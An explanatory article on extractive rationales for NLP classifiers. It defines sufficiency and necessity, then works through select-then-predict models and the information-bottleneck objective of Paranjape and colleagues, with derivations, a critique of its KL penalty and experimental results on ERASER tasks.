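# Sufficient and necessary rationales: the information bottleneck in extractive explanations

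## What is an extractive explanation, and what do "sufficient" and "necessary" mean?

An extractive explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by pointing to part of the input. If a model classifies a film review as positive, the explanation is a few words or sentences copied from that review. Researchers in language processing call the copied part a *rationale* or a *highlight*. A language model can also generate new text as an explanation, either a free-text justification of its answer or step-by-step reasoning before it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats all three as common forms of explanation for language models.

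A neural network classifies a text through numerical operations that no reader can follow, but anyone can read a sentence from that text and judge whether it supports the prediction. Such an extract, called a rationale, helps only if it is related to the prediction in the right way. A rationale is *sufficient* if it alone supports the same prediction as the whole input. It is *necessary* if the rest of the input alone does not support that prediction.

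### Selecting first, predicting second

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that made rationales a working part of the model. The design is a select-then-predict system, which joins two neural networks. The selector, which the paper calls the generator, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. Sampling from these probabilities produces a mask, a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word dropped. The predictor, which the paper calls the encoder, receives only the kept words and outputs the label.

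Lei and colleagues tested it mainly on beer reviews, whose writers rate aspects such as look, smell and palate with up to five stars. A good rationale for a five-star look rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contain reviews and ratings but no marked rationales, so the selector can only learn which words are useful from their effect on the predictor's error.

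In each training step, the selector draws a mask and the predictor estimates the rating from the words the mask keeps. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, plus a penalty for each word kept and another for each switch between kept and dropped words. The second penalty favours phrases over scattered words. Because a mask consists of zeros and ones, gradients can't pass back through it to the selector. Lei and colleagues therefore sample several masks and make the ones with lower loss more likely.

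This makes training difficult, because the predictor learns only from the words it receives, while the selector learns only from the predictor's error. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem and ease it by training a small system to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one. They use newer networks and apply them to images as well as film reviews, but they keep the 2016 division between selector and predictor.

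Lei and colleagues checked the selections against about 1,000 beer reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it describes. When the selector kept 14% of the text, 96% of the words it chose for look were in sentences about look. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. An attention model, which weights words instead of dropping them, reached 81%, 88% and 65%. Before training, they had to remove some of the reviews because people who like a beer tend to rate everything about it highly, and the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of about 0.64. Training rewards words that predict the label, whether or not a person would call them the reason for it, and in data this correlated, a sentence about smell predicts the rating for look fairly well.

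The more common approach takes an existing model that reads the full input and uses a separate procedure to work out which parts mattered to its answer. LIME, a popular tool, feeds the model many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in its answers. Gradient-based methods compute how far a small change to each word's numerical representation would move the output. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for the rationale directly. They leave the trained classifier unchanged and optimize a separate mask for each text, with values between 0 and 1. A low value replaces most of a word with uninformative padding. They look for a mask under which the kept part of the text scores high for the class and the dropped part scores low.

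A mask found this way is a hypothesis about a model that read the whole text, and it can be wrong. In a select-then-predict system, the predictor receives only the words inside the mask, so it cannot have used any others. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, therefore describes explanations extracted this way as faithful "by construction". This guarantee covers only the predictor, because the selector reads the whole text.

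### A review with two reasons

Take a film review of three sentences:

1. The acting is superb.
2. I loved every minute.
3. It runs for two hours.

The verdict is "positive". Suppose that either of the first two sentences alone is enough to support it, and that the running time supports no verdict.

A selection from this review is sufficient if it contains at least one of the first two sentences, "The acting is superb" and "I loved every minute", whether or not it also includes the running time. The running time alone is not sufficient, and neither is an empty selection.

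A selection is necessary only if it contains both of the first two sentences. Removing only "The acting is superb" leaves "I loved every minute", which still shows that the review is positive. If both are removed, the only information left is the running time. "Necessary" describes the selection as a whole, so the entire review also counts as necessary, even though the sentence about the running time is irrelevant.

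### The definitions in symbols

The input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where the parts may be words or sentences. The mask is m = (m₁, …, mₙ), where each mᵢ is 0 or 1. The rationale is z = m ⊙ x, where ⊙ multiplies each part by its mask value, so the dropped parts become zero. The *complement*, (1 − m) ⊙ x, contains the parts that the rationale leaves out. In the film review, the mask (1, 0, 0) makes the acting sentence the rationale and the other two sentences the complement.

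Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, stated the conditions that Brinner and Zarrieß and others build on. With y for the label, sufficiency reads

p(y | z) = p(y | x).

In words, someone who knows only the rationale should assign every label the same probability as someone who knows the whole text.

Taken alone, this condition asks for almost nothing. Set every mᵢ to 1, and the rationale is the text itself, so that both sides of the equation are identical. A selector under no other pressure could hand over every review uncut. The predictor would lose no accuracy, and a reader would learn nothing about the decision. Yu and colleagues therefore add *compactness*, which limits both the number of parts kept and the number of switches:

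Σ mᵢ ≤ s and Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| ≤ c,

for some constants s and c. In the film review, the masks (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both keep two sentences, but the first switches once and the second twice.

The limit on length rules out the full text. The limit on switches has more to do with meaning. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that "good" counts in the opposite direction when it follows "not". Even when there is no "not", a reader needs the neighbouring words to know that.

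Language-processing papers usually call necessity *comprehensiveness*, because if removing a rationale leaves no evidence behind, the rationale must have contained all of it. Dai and Goebel instead use "necessity" to mean excluding unimportant features, which is closer to compactness. A rationale that included the running time would fail their test for necessity, but including it makes no difference under the definition above.

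Papers also differ over whose prediction the rationale has to support. Lei and colleagues say that the kept words should lead the predictor to nearly the same output as the full text would, but their cost function compares the predictor's output on the kept words with the true rating, not with its output on the full text. The equation of Yu and colleagues uses the probability of the true label and does not refer to a particular model. When the goal is to explain a model that reads the full input, a rationale is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from the rationale alone. If that prediction is wrong, the words that reproduce it are still sufficient, though they may be useless for predicting the correct label.

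### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The formal version of necessity, and much of the later theory, relies on three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

*Entropy*, written H(Y), measures how uncertain we are about Y before learning its value. *Lecture 2* (Weissman, 2024) presents it as the average surprise over all outcomes, where an outcome of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. If half of all reviews are positive, the verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. If nine in ten are positive, it has 0.47 bits, and if all are positive, it has 0 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X.

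With capital letters for quantities that vary from text to text, and Zᶜ for the complement, Yu and colleagues can now state comprehensiveness as

H(Y | Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h.

The label must be more uncertain given the complement than given the rationale, by at least some margin h. Suppose a large collection of reviews is built like the example, half with two sentences of praise and half with two sentences of blame. Every review ends with a running time unrelated to the verdict. If a selector always takes both opinions, the complement contains only the running time, so the label has 1 bit of uncertainty given the complement and none given the rationale, and the margin is 1 bit. If the selector takes only the first opinion, the second is in the complement and still reveals the verdict, so the margin is zero. Because entropy is an average over the whole collection, a selector can satisfy the inequality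 with a modest h and still leave decisive evidence outside the rationale in some reviews.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, works through an example that fits the film reviews. If the verdicts are evenly split and a sentence indicates the right one 90% of the time, whichever verdict it indicates, reading it reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The sentence therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the verdict. A sentence unrelated to the verdict carries no information about it.

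Processing a text cannot add information about its label, a result known as the data processing inequality. A rationale computed from the text alone therefore carries at most as much information about the label as the text does, and it is sufficient exactly when the two amounts are equal. The information bottleneck principle weighs the information a rationale carries about the label against the information it retains about the text. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses this principle to train a model that selects whole sentences.

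The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q. It is the average of log₂(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Suppose a selector keeps a sentence with probability 1/2, and a fixed reference probability is 1/4. The divergence from the reference is 0.21 bits, and it would be zero if the two probabilities were equal. Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.19 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be.

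### Faithfulness and plausibility

Sufficiency and necessity concern the relation between a rationale and a prediction. Whether people find the rationale convincing is a separate matter, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two does harm. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and *plausible* if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used, which may be the worst case.

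The same problem can arise with the film review. Suppose a full-input model has learned from its training data that two-hour films get good reviews, and bases its decision on the running time. The faithful explanation would then highlight "It runs for two hours", even though that would look absurd. Highlighting "The acting is superb" would satisfy nearly every reader but would be false.

Human approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. The 96% that Lei and colleagues reported measures how often the selected words fell where annotators expected them. As DeYoung and colleagues note, such agreement shows plausibility but doesn't establish what a model relied on. Any argument that Lei's system is faithful has to rest on its design. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that marks random content words when the model is right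 and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with the tool, because sensible-looking marks would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decided. Sun calls this practical benefit utility and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

Researchers more often test faithfulness by intervening on the input. They delete the rationale to score its necessity, or everything except the rationale to score its sufficiency, and measure how the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests for models whose design is supposed to make them interpretable. Attention weights were once thought to provide interpretability, but later studies cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to pass on every input, since an explanation simplifies the model's process and will sometimes depart from it. They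 would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

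## How does the information bottleneck turn brevity and sufficiency into one training objective?

Yu and colleagues limit how many words a selector may keep, which prevents it from selecting the whole text. The information bottleneck instead penalizes the information in the rationale and adds this penalty to the error in predicting the label.

### Compressing for a purpose

A sound recording of a sentence contains far more information than a transcript of it. Someone who needs only the words can discard most of the recording, while someone who wants to identify the speaker has to keep different details. The classical theory of lossy compression needs a formula for how bad each loss is, and nobody could write down the right one for speech. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) instead chose a second variable Y, such as the transcript, and counted as relevant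 whatever helps to predict it.

With X for the original and Z for the compressed version, they minimize

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The number β sets how many bits about X are worth keeping for one bit about Y. Suppose each film review contains 50 bits of information, the verdicts are evenly split, and the text always determines the verdict. Keeping nothing scores 0, keeping only the verdict scores 1 − β, and keeping the full text scores 50 − β. The lowest score is best, so it is best to keep only the verdict if β is above 1 and nothing if β is below 1. Keeping the full text is never best, because its other 49 bits raise the score without helping to predict the verdict.

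Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best compression. It assigns a text x to a code z with a probability proportional to

p(z) exp(−β KL[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z)]),

so texts that imply similar label probabilities tend to share a code. Their algorithm finds these probabilities by repeatedly updating tables with an entry for every possible input and code. That works for small, finite sets of inputs, but no table could list every possible film review.

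### Two bounds that a neural network can train on

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the principle usable with neural networks. They maximize

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z).

Here β multiplies the compression term, whereas in the 1999 formula it multiplies the label term. Dividing the 1999 formula by −β gives I(Z; Y) − (1/β) I(X; Z), so one β is the reciprocal of the other. A large β therefore makes Z retain a lot about the label in the 1999 version but compresses Z heavily in the 2016 version. Alemi and colleagues point this out in a footnote. The two are easy to confuse because Paranjape and colleagues print the 1999 formula and then a loss based on the 2016 one, with the same letter in both.

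A network can't compute either mutual information term exactly. The label term depends on p(y | z), the true probability of a label given a code, and the compression term depends on p(z), how often each code occurs overall. Computing either distribution requires averaging over all possible texts. Alemi and colleagues replace each with a tractable distribution and use the fact that KL divergence is never negative to bound the two terms.

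For the label term, the definition gives

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y | z)],

where E is an average over the data and the encoder's random choices. A predictor network q(y | z) takes the place of p(y | z). On average, the wrong distribution never gives the labels a higher log-probability than the right one, so

I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y | z)].

The entropy H(Y) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The remaining term, with its sign reversed, is E[−log q(y | z)], the cross-entropy loss that classifiers usually minimize.

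In the last section's example, a sentence indicates the right verdict 90% of the time and so carries 0.53 bits of information about it. That is 0.368 nats in natural logarithms, which this section uses from here on. If the predictor has learned to assign only 70% probability to the verdict the sentence indicates, its cross-entropy is 0.441 nats, and the bound on the sentence's information is 0.693 − 0.441 = 0.252 nats. The missing 0.116 nats is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predictor's, which shrinks as the predictor improves.

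For the compression term, the definition is

I(X; Z) = E[log p(z | x) − log p(z)].

A reference distribution r(z), called the prior, takes the place of p(z). Because r(z) fits the codes no better than p(z) does, the substitution can only make the expression larger:

I(X; Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))].

The excess is the KL divergence between p(z) and r(z). Alemi and colleagues use a fixed prior in their experiments. *InfoCons* (2025), which applies the bottleneck to 3D point clouds, gives the prior learnable parameters so that it can move closer to p(z).

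Together, the two bounds give a loss to minimize:

E[−log q(y | z)] + β E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))].

Alemi and colleagues tested this objective on images of handwritten digits, using a code of 256 noisy numbers. With β at 0.001, the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. When β rose above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the code carried less than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart.

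### A bottleneck made of the input's own parts

To serve as an explanation, Z has to consist of parts of the input. A vector of 256 noisy numbers explains nothing to a reader, and neither does the ideal code for the film reviews, which is just the verdict.

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) does this for models that are already trained. Y is the existing model's output, not the true label. A selector picks k chunks of the input, for instance five words of a film review, and a second network predicts that output from those chunks alone. The loss follows the 2016 pattern, combining a cross-entropy with a KL divergence between the selector's probabilities and a prior.

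Their derivation of the KL term has a weak step. Writing M for the mask and Z for the selected text, they show that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; M) + H(X),

then drop H(X) because it is constant and bound I(X; M) by the KL divergence. But no rationale can carry more information about a text than the text contains, so I(X; Z) never exceeds H(X) in the first place. The inequality is true of every rationale, including the full text, and making I(X; M) smaller doesn't guarantee that the rationale carries any less.

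The choice of k keeps these explanations short. Paranjape and colleagues object that the method has no sparse prior, so it can't guarantee a rationale smaller than the input or control the trade-off between length and accuracy. This is a fair description of the KL term, but choosing k in advance does fix the length.

Bang and colleagues regard information and length as complementary. They compare two equally long explanations, "great, great" and "great, thought provoking", of a positive review that uses "great" many times. They argue that the mutual information penalty favours the second because the first is redundant. By the definition of mutual information, however, "great, great" should incur the smaller penalty, because a repeated word reveals little more about the review. The reason to reject "great, great" comes from the label term, since the second "great" adds nothing about the verdict.

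Setting β to zero turns their method into an earlier one called L2X, so comparing the two shows what the KL term contributes. They measured how often the second network, given only the selected parts, matched the original model. With five words per film review, the two matched 65.7% of the time with the KL term and 63.8% without it. With three chunks of five words, they matched 66.0% of the time with the term and 69.4% without it. On handwritten digits, with four small patches per image, the KL term raised the match rate from 65.0% to 77.5%. These figures are the best of three runs for each method. The film review results are too close and mixed to show much benefit from the KL term.

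### The sparse prior

Paranjape and colleagues train the selector and the predictor together on the true labels, and build the desired length into the prior. The selector keeps each sentence j with a probability θⱼ(x), independently of the others. Under the prior, every sentence in every text has the same fixed probability π of being in the rationale. Their loss for one text is

E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(θⱼ(x) ‖ π),

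where the divergence between two such yes-or-no probabilities is

KL(θ ‖ π) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π)).

The cross-entropy rewards sufficiency, since the predictor has only the rationale to work with. The KL term is supposed to supply brevity.

If people marked 10% of the text as evidence in a sample of the data, π can be set to 0.1. Otherwise, researchers can tune it. Paranjape and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.50 and chose those that gave the best agreement with human rationales on held-out data: 0.40 for film reviews, 0.25 for one reading-comprehension dataset and 0.20 for their other tasks. So although the selector learns without marked rationales, the choice of π depends on them. They fixed β at 1 because changing it made little difference, so π sets the balance between brevity and sufficiency, as β does in the earlier formulas.

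Both networks start from BERT, a pretrained language model that reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The selector reads the whole text, represents each sentence by joining BERT's vectors for its first and last tokens, and converts that representation into a probability. The predictor applies the mask in every layer, so a dropped sentence can't influence the prediction through its neighbours. If the task includes a question, the predictor always sees it.

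Some documents in two of the datasets run to several thousand tokens. For these, the selector receives only the passage most similar to the question, as measured by a word-matching score, so the loss doesn't affect which passage is chosen.

Paranjape and colleagues found the training method of Lei and colleagues unstable and replaced it with Gumbel-Softmax. This technique adds random noise to a sentence's log-probability, divides the result by a constant called the temperature, which they set to 0.7, and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A sentence's mask value may be 0.93 or 0.08 instead of exactly 1 or 0. Small changes in the selector then produce small changes in the loss, so gradients can flow back through the mask. A lower temperature brings the values closer to 0 and 1.

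The drawback is that, during training, the predictor receives faint traces of sentences that the mask mostly removes. Bang and colleagues, who use a version of the same technique, measured the effect. With five words per film review, their second network matched the original model 74.4% of the time when it received the soft masks, and 65.7% when all other words were set to zero.

At test time, instead of sampling, the model gives the predictor the proportion π of sentences with the highest probabilities, or two sentences out of ten when π is 0.2. This makes the output repeatable and ensures that all methods in a comparison select the same proportion. The proportion is also the same for every text, whether its evidence fills one sentence or five.

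Paranjape and colleagues also train a version that learns from human-marked rationales for some of the texts. It replaces the KL term with a loss that penalizes disagreement with those marks, so it doesn't use the information bottleneck to learn what to select.

### What a selection costs

Take a text of ten sentences, with π = 0.2. A sentence with a selection probability of 0.9 adds

0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) = 1.146 nats

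to the penalty, and a sentence with a probability of 0.05 adds 0.094 nats. The totals for five selectors are:

| Selection probabilities | Average number of sentences kept | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| All ten at 0 | 0 | 2.23 |
| Two at 0.9, eight at 0.05 | 2.2 | 3.04 |
| Two at 1, eight at 0 | 2.0 | 5.00 |
| All ten at 1 | 10.0 | 16.1 |

Keeping every sentence incurs by far the largest penalty, as it should. The rest of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty measures information about the text. A selector that keeps a random 20% of the sentences has zero penalty, yet it passes on two sentences on average, with all the information they contain. A selector that always keeps the first two sentences has a penalty of 5.00 nats on every text, even though its mask never changes and so reveals nothing about the text. Keeping no sentences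 incurs a larger penalty than keeping a random two.

The penalty measures how far the selection probabilities are from π. Averaged over texts, it equals I(X; M), the information that the mask carries about the text, plus the KL divergence between the overall distribution of masks and the prior. For the selector that always takes the first two sentences, I(X; M) is zero, so the whole penalty comes from the KL divergence. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) treats randomness as the bottleneck. Noise blocks the parts of a graph that don't matter, and training reduces the noise for those that do. The ten-sentence example also fits this reading, because selecting a sentence at random with probability π adds no penalty, while moving that probability toward 0 or 1 does.

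Rearranging the formula for a single sentence makes the comparison with an ordinary length penalty exact:

KL(θ ‖ π) = θ log((1 − π)/π) − H(θ) − log(1 − π),

where H(θ) is the entropy of the choice between keeping and dropping. The first term is a length penalty. At π = 0.2 it charges log 4, or 1.386 nats, for each sentence kept. The entropy term is a discount for being undecided, and the last term is a constant. At π = 0.5 the charge for length disappears, and above 0.5 it becomes a reward, which is why Paranjape and colleagues restrict π to values below one half.

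*ASSS* (2026), a data selection method, uses nearly the same expression without a prior. It replaces the compression term with the expected selection rate and subtracts a small multiple of the entropy. In *TimeX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the KL penalty to explain time series classifications, but they derive it from an objective that adds the entropy to make each choice nearly certain. Their entropy term has the wrong sign, since the table shows a higher penalty for two sentences at 1 and eight at 0 than for the less certain selection in the row above.

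Most work on rationales penalizes length directly. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the usual training loss as cross-entropy plus terms for compactness and coherence, much as in 2016. For comparison, Paranjape and colleagues train one system with a penalty of λ for every sentence kept, and another with a penalty only for length beyond a target.

A plain length penalty puts the same downward pressure on every selection probability, whatever its value, until the loss in accuracy offsets it. A penalty with a target length stops at the target but does nothing to lengthen a rationale that falls short of it. The KL penalty raises probabilities that are below π and lowers those above it, so for a sentence that makes no difference to the prediction, the penalty is lowest at π, not zero. In the paper's experiments, the average length of the rationales stayed close to π with the KL penalty,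 while the length penalty with a target often produced rationales shorter than the target.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose that one of the ten sentences settles an evenly split positive-or-negative verdict and the other nine are irrelevant. Without the decisive sentence, the best possible predictor has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, and with it, zero. The part of the loss that depends on this sentence's probability is therefore

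0.693 (1 − θ) + β KL(θ ‖ 0.2).

If β = 1, the minimum is at θ = 1/3. Under the loss exactly as written, an ideal selector would therefore drop the only useful sentence two times out of three, because raising θ further would increase the β-weighted penalty more than it would reduce the prediction loss. To bring θ up to 0.9, β would have to be about 0.19. The problem doesn't show at test time, because a sentence at 1/3 still ranks above nine sentences at 0.2 and is selected. The probabilities therefore rank the sentences but don't measure how much each one matters.

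### The term that the derivation drops

Paranjape and colleagues present their loss as a bound on the information bottleneck, but one step of the derivation from I(X; Z) to the KL penalty drops the information in the selected sentences.

Consider the place in the rationale that belongs to sentence j. It holds either the sentence or a blank. The selector leaves a blank with probability 1 − θ and the prior does so with probability 1 − π. The selector puts in the actual sentence with probability θ. The prior puts in some sentence with probability π, but it doesn't depend on the text, so the chance that it puts in this particular sentence is only π p(x), where p(x) is the probability of those words occurring. The divergence between the two is

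(1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π)) + θ log(θ/(π p(x))) = KL(θ ‖ π) − θ log p(x).

The extra term, −θ(x) log p(x), is the surprise of the sentence multiplied by the probability of keeping it, so it penalizes the information in the words themselves. A stock phrase that accounts for one sentence in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6 nats, and a sentence that appears once in a million has 13.8. At a selection probability of 0.9, the extra term is 4.1 nats for the stock phrase and 12.4 for the rare sentence. The loss leaves this term out, and the penalty it keeps is 1.146 nats for both.

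The paper replaces the average of this term with πH(X) and drops it as a constant. This requires two assumptions. Paranjape and colleagues state the first, that θ(x) and log p(x) are uncorrelated, so the selector is no more likely to keep a surprising sentence than a predictable one. The average is then the mean selection probability times H(X). The second assumption is that this mean equals π. Otherwise, the term still depends on how much the selector keeps.

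Training pulls the mean towards π but doesn't fix it there. The first assumption is harder to defend, because a selector is meant to choose some sentences over others. A good selector will favour predictable sentences if verdicts in film reviews tend to come in stock phrases, or surprising ones if the evidence lies in specific details.

Another way to see what is lost is to split the information in a rationale into two parts. If the predictor can tell which sentences are blank, then

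I(X; Z) = I(X; M) + H(Z | M).

The first part is the information that the choice of sentences reveals about the text, and the second is the information in the chosen sentences themselves. The KL penalty limits the first part, but the second is usually much larger, and only the dropped term accounted for it.

Paranjape and colleagues also warn that a mask made entirely of ones is independent of the text, so it contains zero information about it, even though the rationale is then the whole text. They rely on a small π to rule this out. The penalty for keeping all ten sentences is 16.1 nats at π = 0.2, but only 0.2 nats at π = 0.98.

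One of their experiments shows why fixing π matters. When they let training choose its value, πH(X) was no longer constant. With that term left out of the objective, the proportion rose to 0.98 for film reviews and 0.96 for a fact-checking dataset, so the system kept nearly everything. They then put the term back, with an adjustable number in place of the unknown H(X), and the proportions fell to 0.45 and 0.14, compared with hand-tuned values of 0.40 and 0.20. The restored term penalizes π, and the researcher has to choose its weight, much like the λ in a length penalty.

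Ignoring how much information the words carry may still be right for explanations, because readers care about length. Liu and colleagues construct a time series in which a single measurement determines the label. Because that measurement is continuous, it carries infinite information about the series. The true bottleneck would therefore select a long run of earlier yes-or-no values instead, although the single measurement is a better explanation. For text, a faithful version of I(X; Z) could likewise penalize one unusual but decisive sentence more than several stock phrases. The KL penalty counts common and unusual sentences equally, which suits readers better but weakens the claim that the loss follows from the bottleneck.

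*Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026), on diagnosis from recordings of brain activity, first selects evidence and then compresses it into a noisy code. One loss term makes the selection sparse, and a separate KL term applies to the code. Because the code is the classifier's only input, the KL term limits how much information from the recording can affect the prediction during training.

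### Nothing in the loss looks at the complement

In the loss of Paranjape and colleagues, the cross-entropy depends on the rationale and the KL penalty depends on the selection probabilities. Neither term involves running a predictor on the complement, so the loss is the same whether the complement is enough to reveal the label or useless for predicting it. Neither term measures whether the mask itself can reveal the label.

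The conference slides for *Information Bottleneck for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describe a rationale as both necessary and sufficient. The paper pairs "sufficient" with conciseness and "necessary" with faithfulness, which it obtains by giving the predictor only the rationale. That makes a rationale necessary only in the sense that this predictor has no other evidence. A system can meet the slides' condition by design on every input and still leave a second, equally good reason in the text outside the rationale.

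## How much accuracy does a short rationale cost?

A model that receives only part of an input usually makes more mistakes than one that receives all of it. In published experiments, the loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Much of this loss comes from selecting the wrong parts. Models that receive well-chosen parts are often nearly as accurate as models that receive the whole input, and sometimes more accurate.

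### Six datasets in 2020

Paranjape and colleagues tested their bottleneck objective on beer reviews and on five tasks from the ERASER benchmark. In Movies, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In FEVER, it decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In Evidence Inference, it decides whether a medical study found that a treatment increased, decreased or did not significantly change an outcome.

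Every system in the main comparison used BERT-base, and each score is the average of five training runs with different random seeds. For the ERASER tasks, the score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The bottleneck model kept 40% of the sentences in Movies, 25% in MultiRC and 20% in the other datasets.

| Task | Full input | Bottleneck | Length penalty with a target | Rationales marked for 25% of training texts | Human-marked sentences only |
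|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 44.7 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

The bottleneck model scored 0.4 points lower than the full-input model on BoolQ, 4.7 to 5.8 points lower on MultiRC, FEVER and Evidence Inference, and 7.0 points lower on Movies, even though it kept the most text there. On the beer reviews, where the task was to predict the appearance rating, its mean squared error was 0.016, against 0.015 for the full-input model. Paranjape and colleagues report losses of 0.5 to 10% of the full-input score, but the loss on Evidence Inference is 11%.

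The selector had little accuracy to lose on BoolQ, so its small loss there is less impressive than it looks. BoolQ articles are so long that even the "full-input" model receives only one passage from each, and it often can't answer the question from that passage.

The last column of the table comes from a model that saw only the sentences people had marked as evidence, in both training and testing. It beat the full-input model on all five tasks, so a short text need not reduce accuracy if it contains the right sentences. The comparison favours the marked sentences, though, because the people who marked them had already worked out the answer. The figures for BoolQ and Evidence Inference are probably swapped, since they appear the other way round in the paper's validation results (71.7 and 85.4), but in either order the model that saw only marked sentences scores well above the full-input model.

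Paranjape and colleagues also trained a system without encouraging short rationales, then cut its rationales to the same length as the others at test time. It scored 1.9 to 5.8 points below the bottleneck model. They suggest that a sparsity term helps a model generalize. A simpler explanation is that this system's predictor was trained on long rationales but tested on short ones.

These scores may not be the best that rationales of these lengths can achieve, because the researchers chose their settings for agreement with human rationales, not for task accuracy. For the beer reviews, they had to choose the settings on the test set because only that set has marked rationales.

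### The bottleneck against a length penalty

The fairest baseline in these experiments is the model penalized only for rationale length beyond a target. The bottleneck model beat it on every task, by 0.4 points on MultiRC and by 1.4 to 2.2 on the other ERASER tasks. Paranjape and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between seeds, but they saw differences of up to 0.5 points between graphics processors, which is larger than the lead on MultiRC.

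The two methods differed more in how well they controlled length. On BoolQ, with a target of 0.20, the bottleneck selector kept an average of 0.22 of the sentences, and the selector with the length penalty kept 0.04. On MultiRC, with a target of 0.25, the averages were 0.26 and 0.11. On Movies and FEVER, both methods came close to the target.

A BoolQ passage has up to 25 sentences, so the predictor trained with the length penalty typically received about one sentence in training but the fixed 20%, or five sentences, in the test. This mismatch may explain some of the bottleneck's lead, but it can't explain all of it, because the lead was largest on Movies, where both selectors were near the target length. Many later systems control length similarly with a simpler penalty on departures from the target in either direction. Paranjape and colleagues did not test that version.

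They also compared the selections with human rationales. On a measure that counts a selected passage as a match if it overlaps sufficiently with a marked one, the bottleneck scored 39.6 on Movies, against 34.4 for the length penalty with a target, and 45.5 on FEVER, against 44.9. They report relative improvements of up to 80% over the better length penalty, but the largest in their main test results is 35%, for word-by-word overlap on Evidence Inference. On Movies and MultiRC, the full-input model had higher overlap scores than any selector trained without marked rationales. That model selects nothing, so its entire input was presumably scored as the rationale. Overlap scores are weak evidence of a good selection if the whole text can score higher than a selection from it.

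Letting training choose π gives another estimate of how much accuracy is lost when rationales are short, because the architecture stays the same. Without the entropy term, the system kept nearly every sentence and scored 91.0 on the Movies validation data. Restoring the term cut the selection to 45% and lowered the score to 87.0. On FEVER, restoring it cut the selection to 14% and lowered the score from 88.5 to 85.6. The length penalty also failed when training could choose its target, because the target and the selection both rose to nearly the full text and the penalty vanished.

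### What marked rationales add

If poor selection causes most of the accuracy loss, training the selector on good examples should help. Paranjape and colleagues trained a version of the model with human-marked rationales for 25% of the training texts. It came within 0.7 points of the full-input model on FEVER and within 0.4 on MultiRC. Its overlap with human rationales rose from 45.5 to 66.6 on FEVER and from 24.3 to 54.4 on MultiRC. Marking more texts brought diminishing returns.

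The marks helped less on the other tasks. On Movies, the score rose by 1.4 points but stayed 5.6 points below that of the full-input model. On BoolQ, the score fell from 65.2 to 63.4 even though overlap with human rationales nearly doubled. Paranjape and colleagues still count BoolQ as a success.

The gain on Evidence Inference was only 0.4 points, probably because of the step that picks one passage from each long article before the selector runs. Only 51.8% of those passages contain any marked evidence, so the selector often has none to choose. A different system, which learned from marked rationales and used a version of BERT trained on scientific text, scored 70.8.

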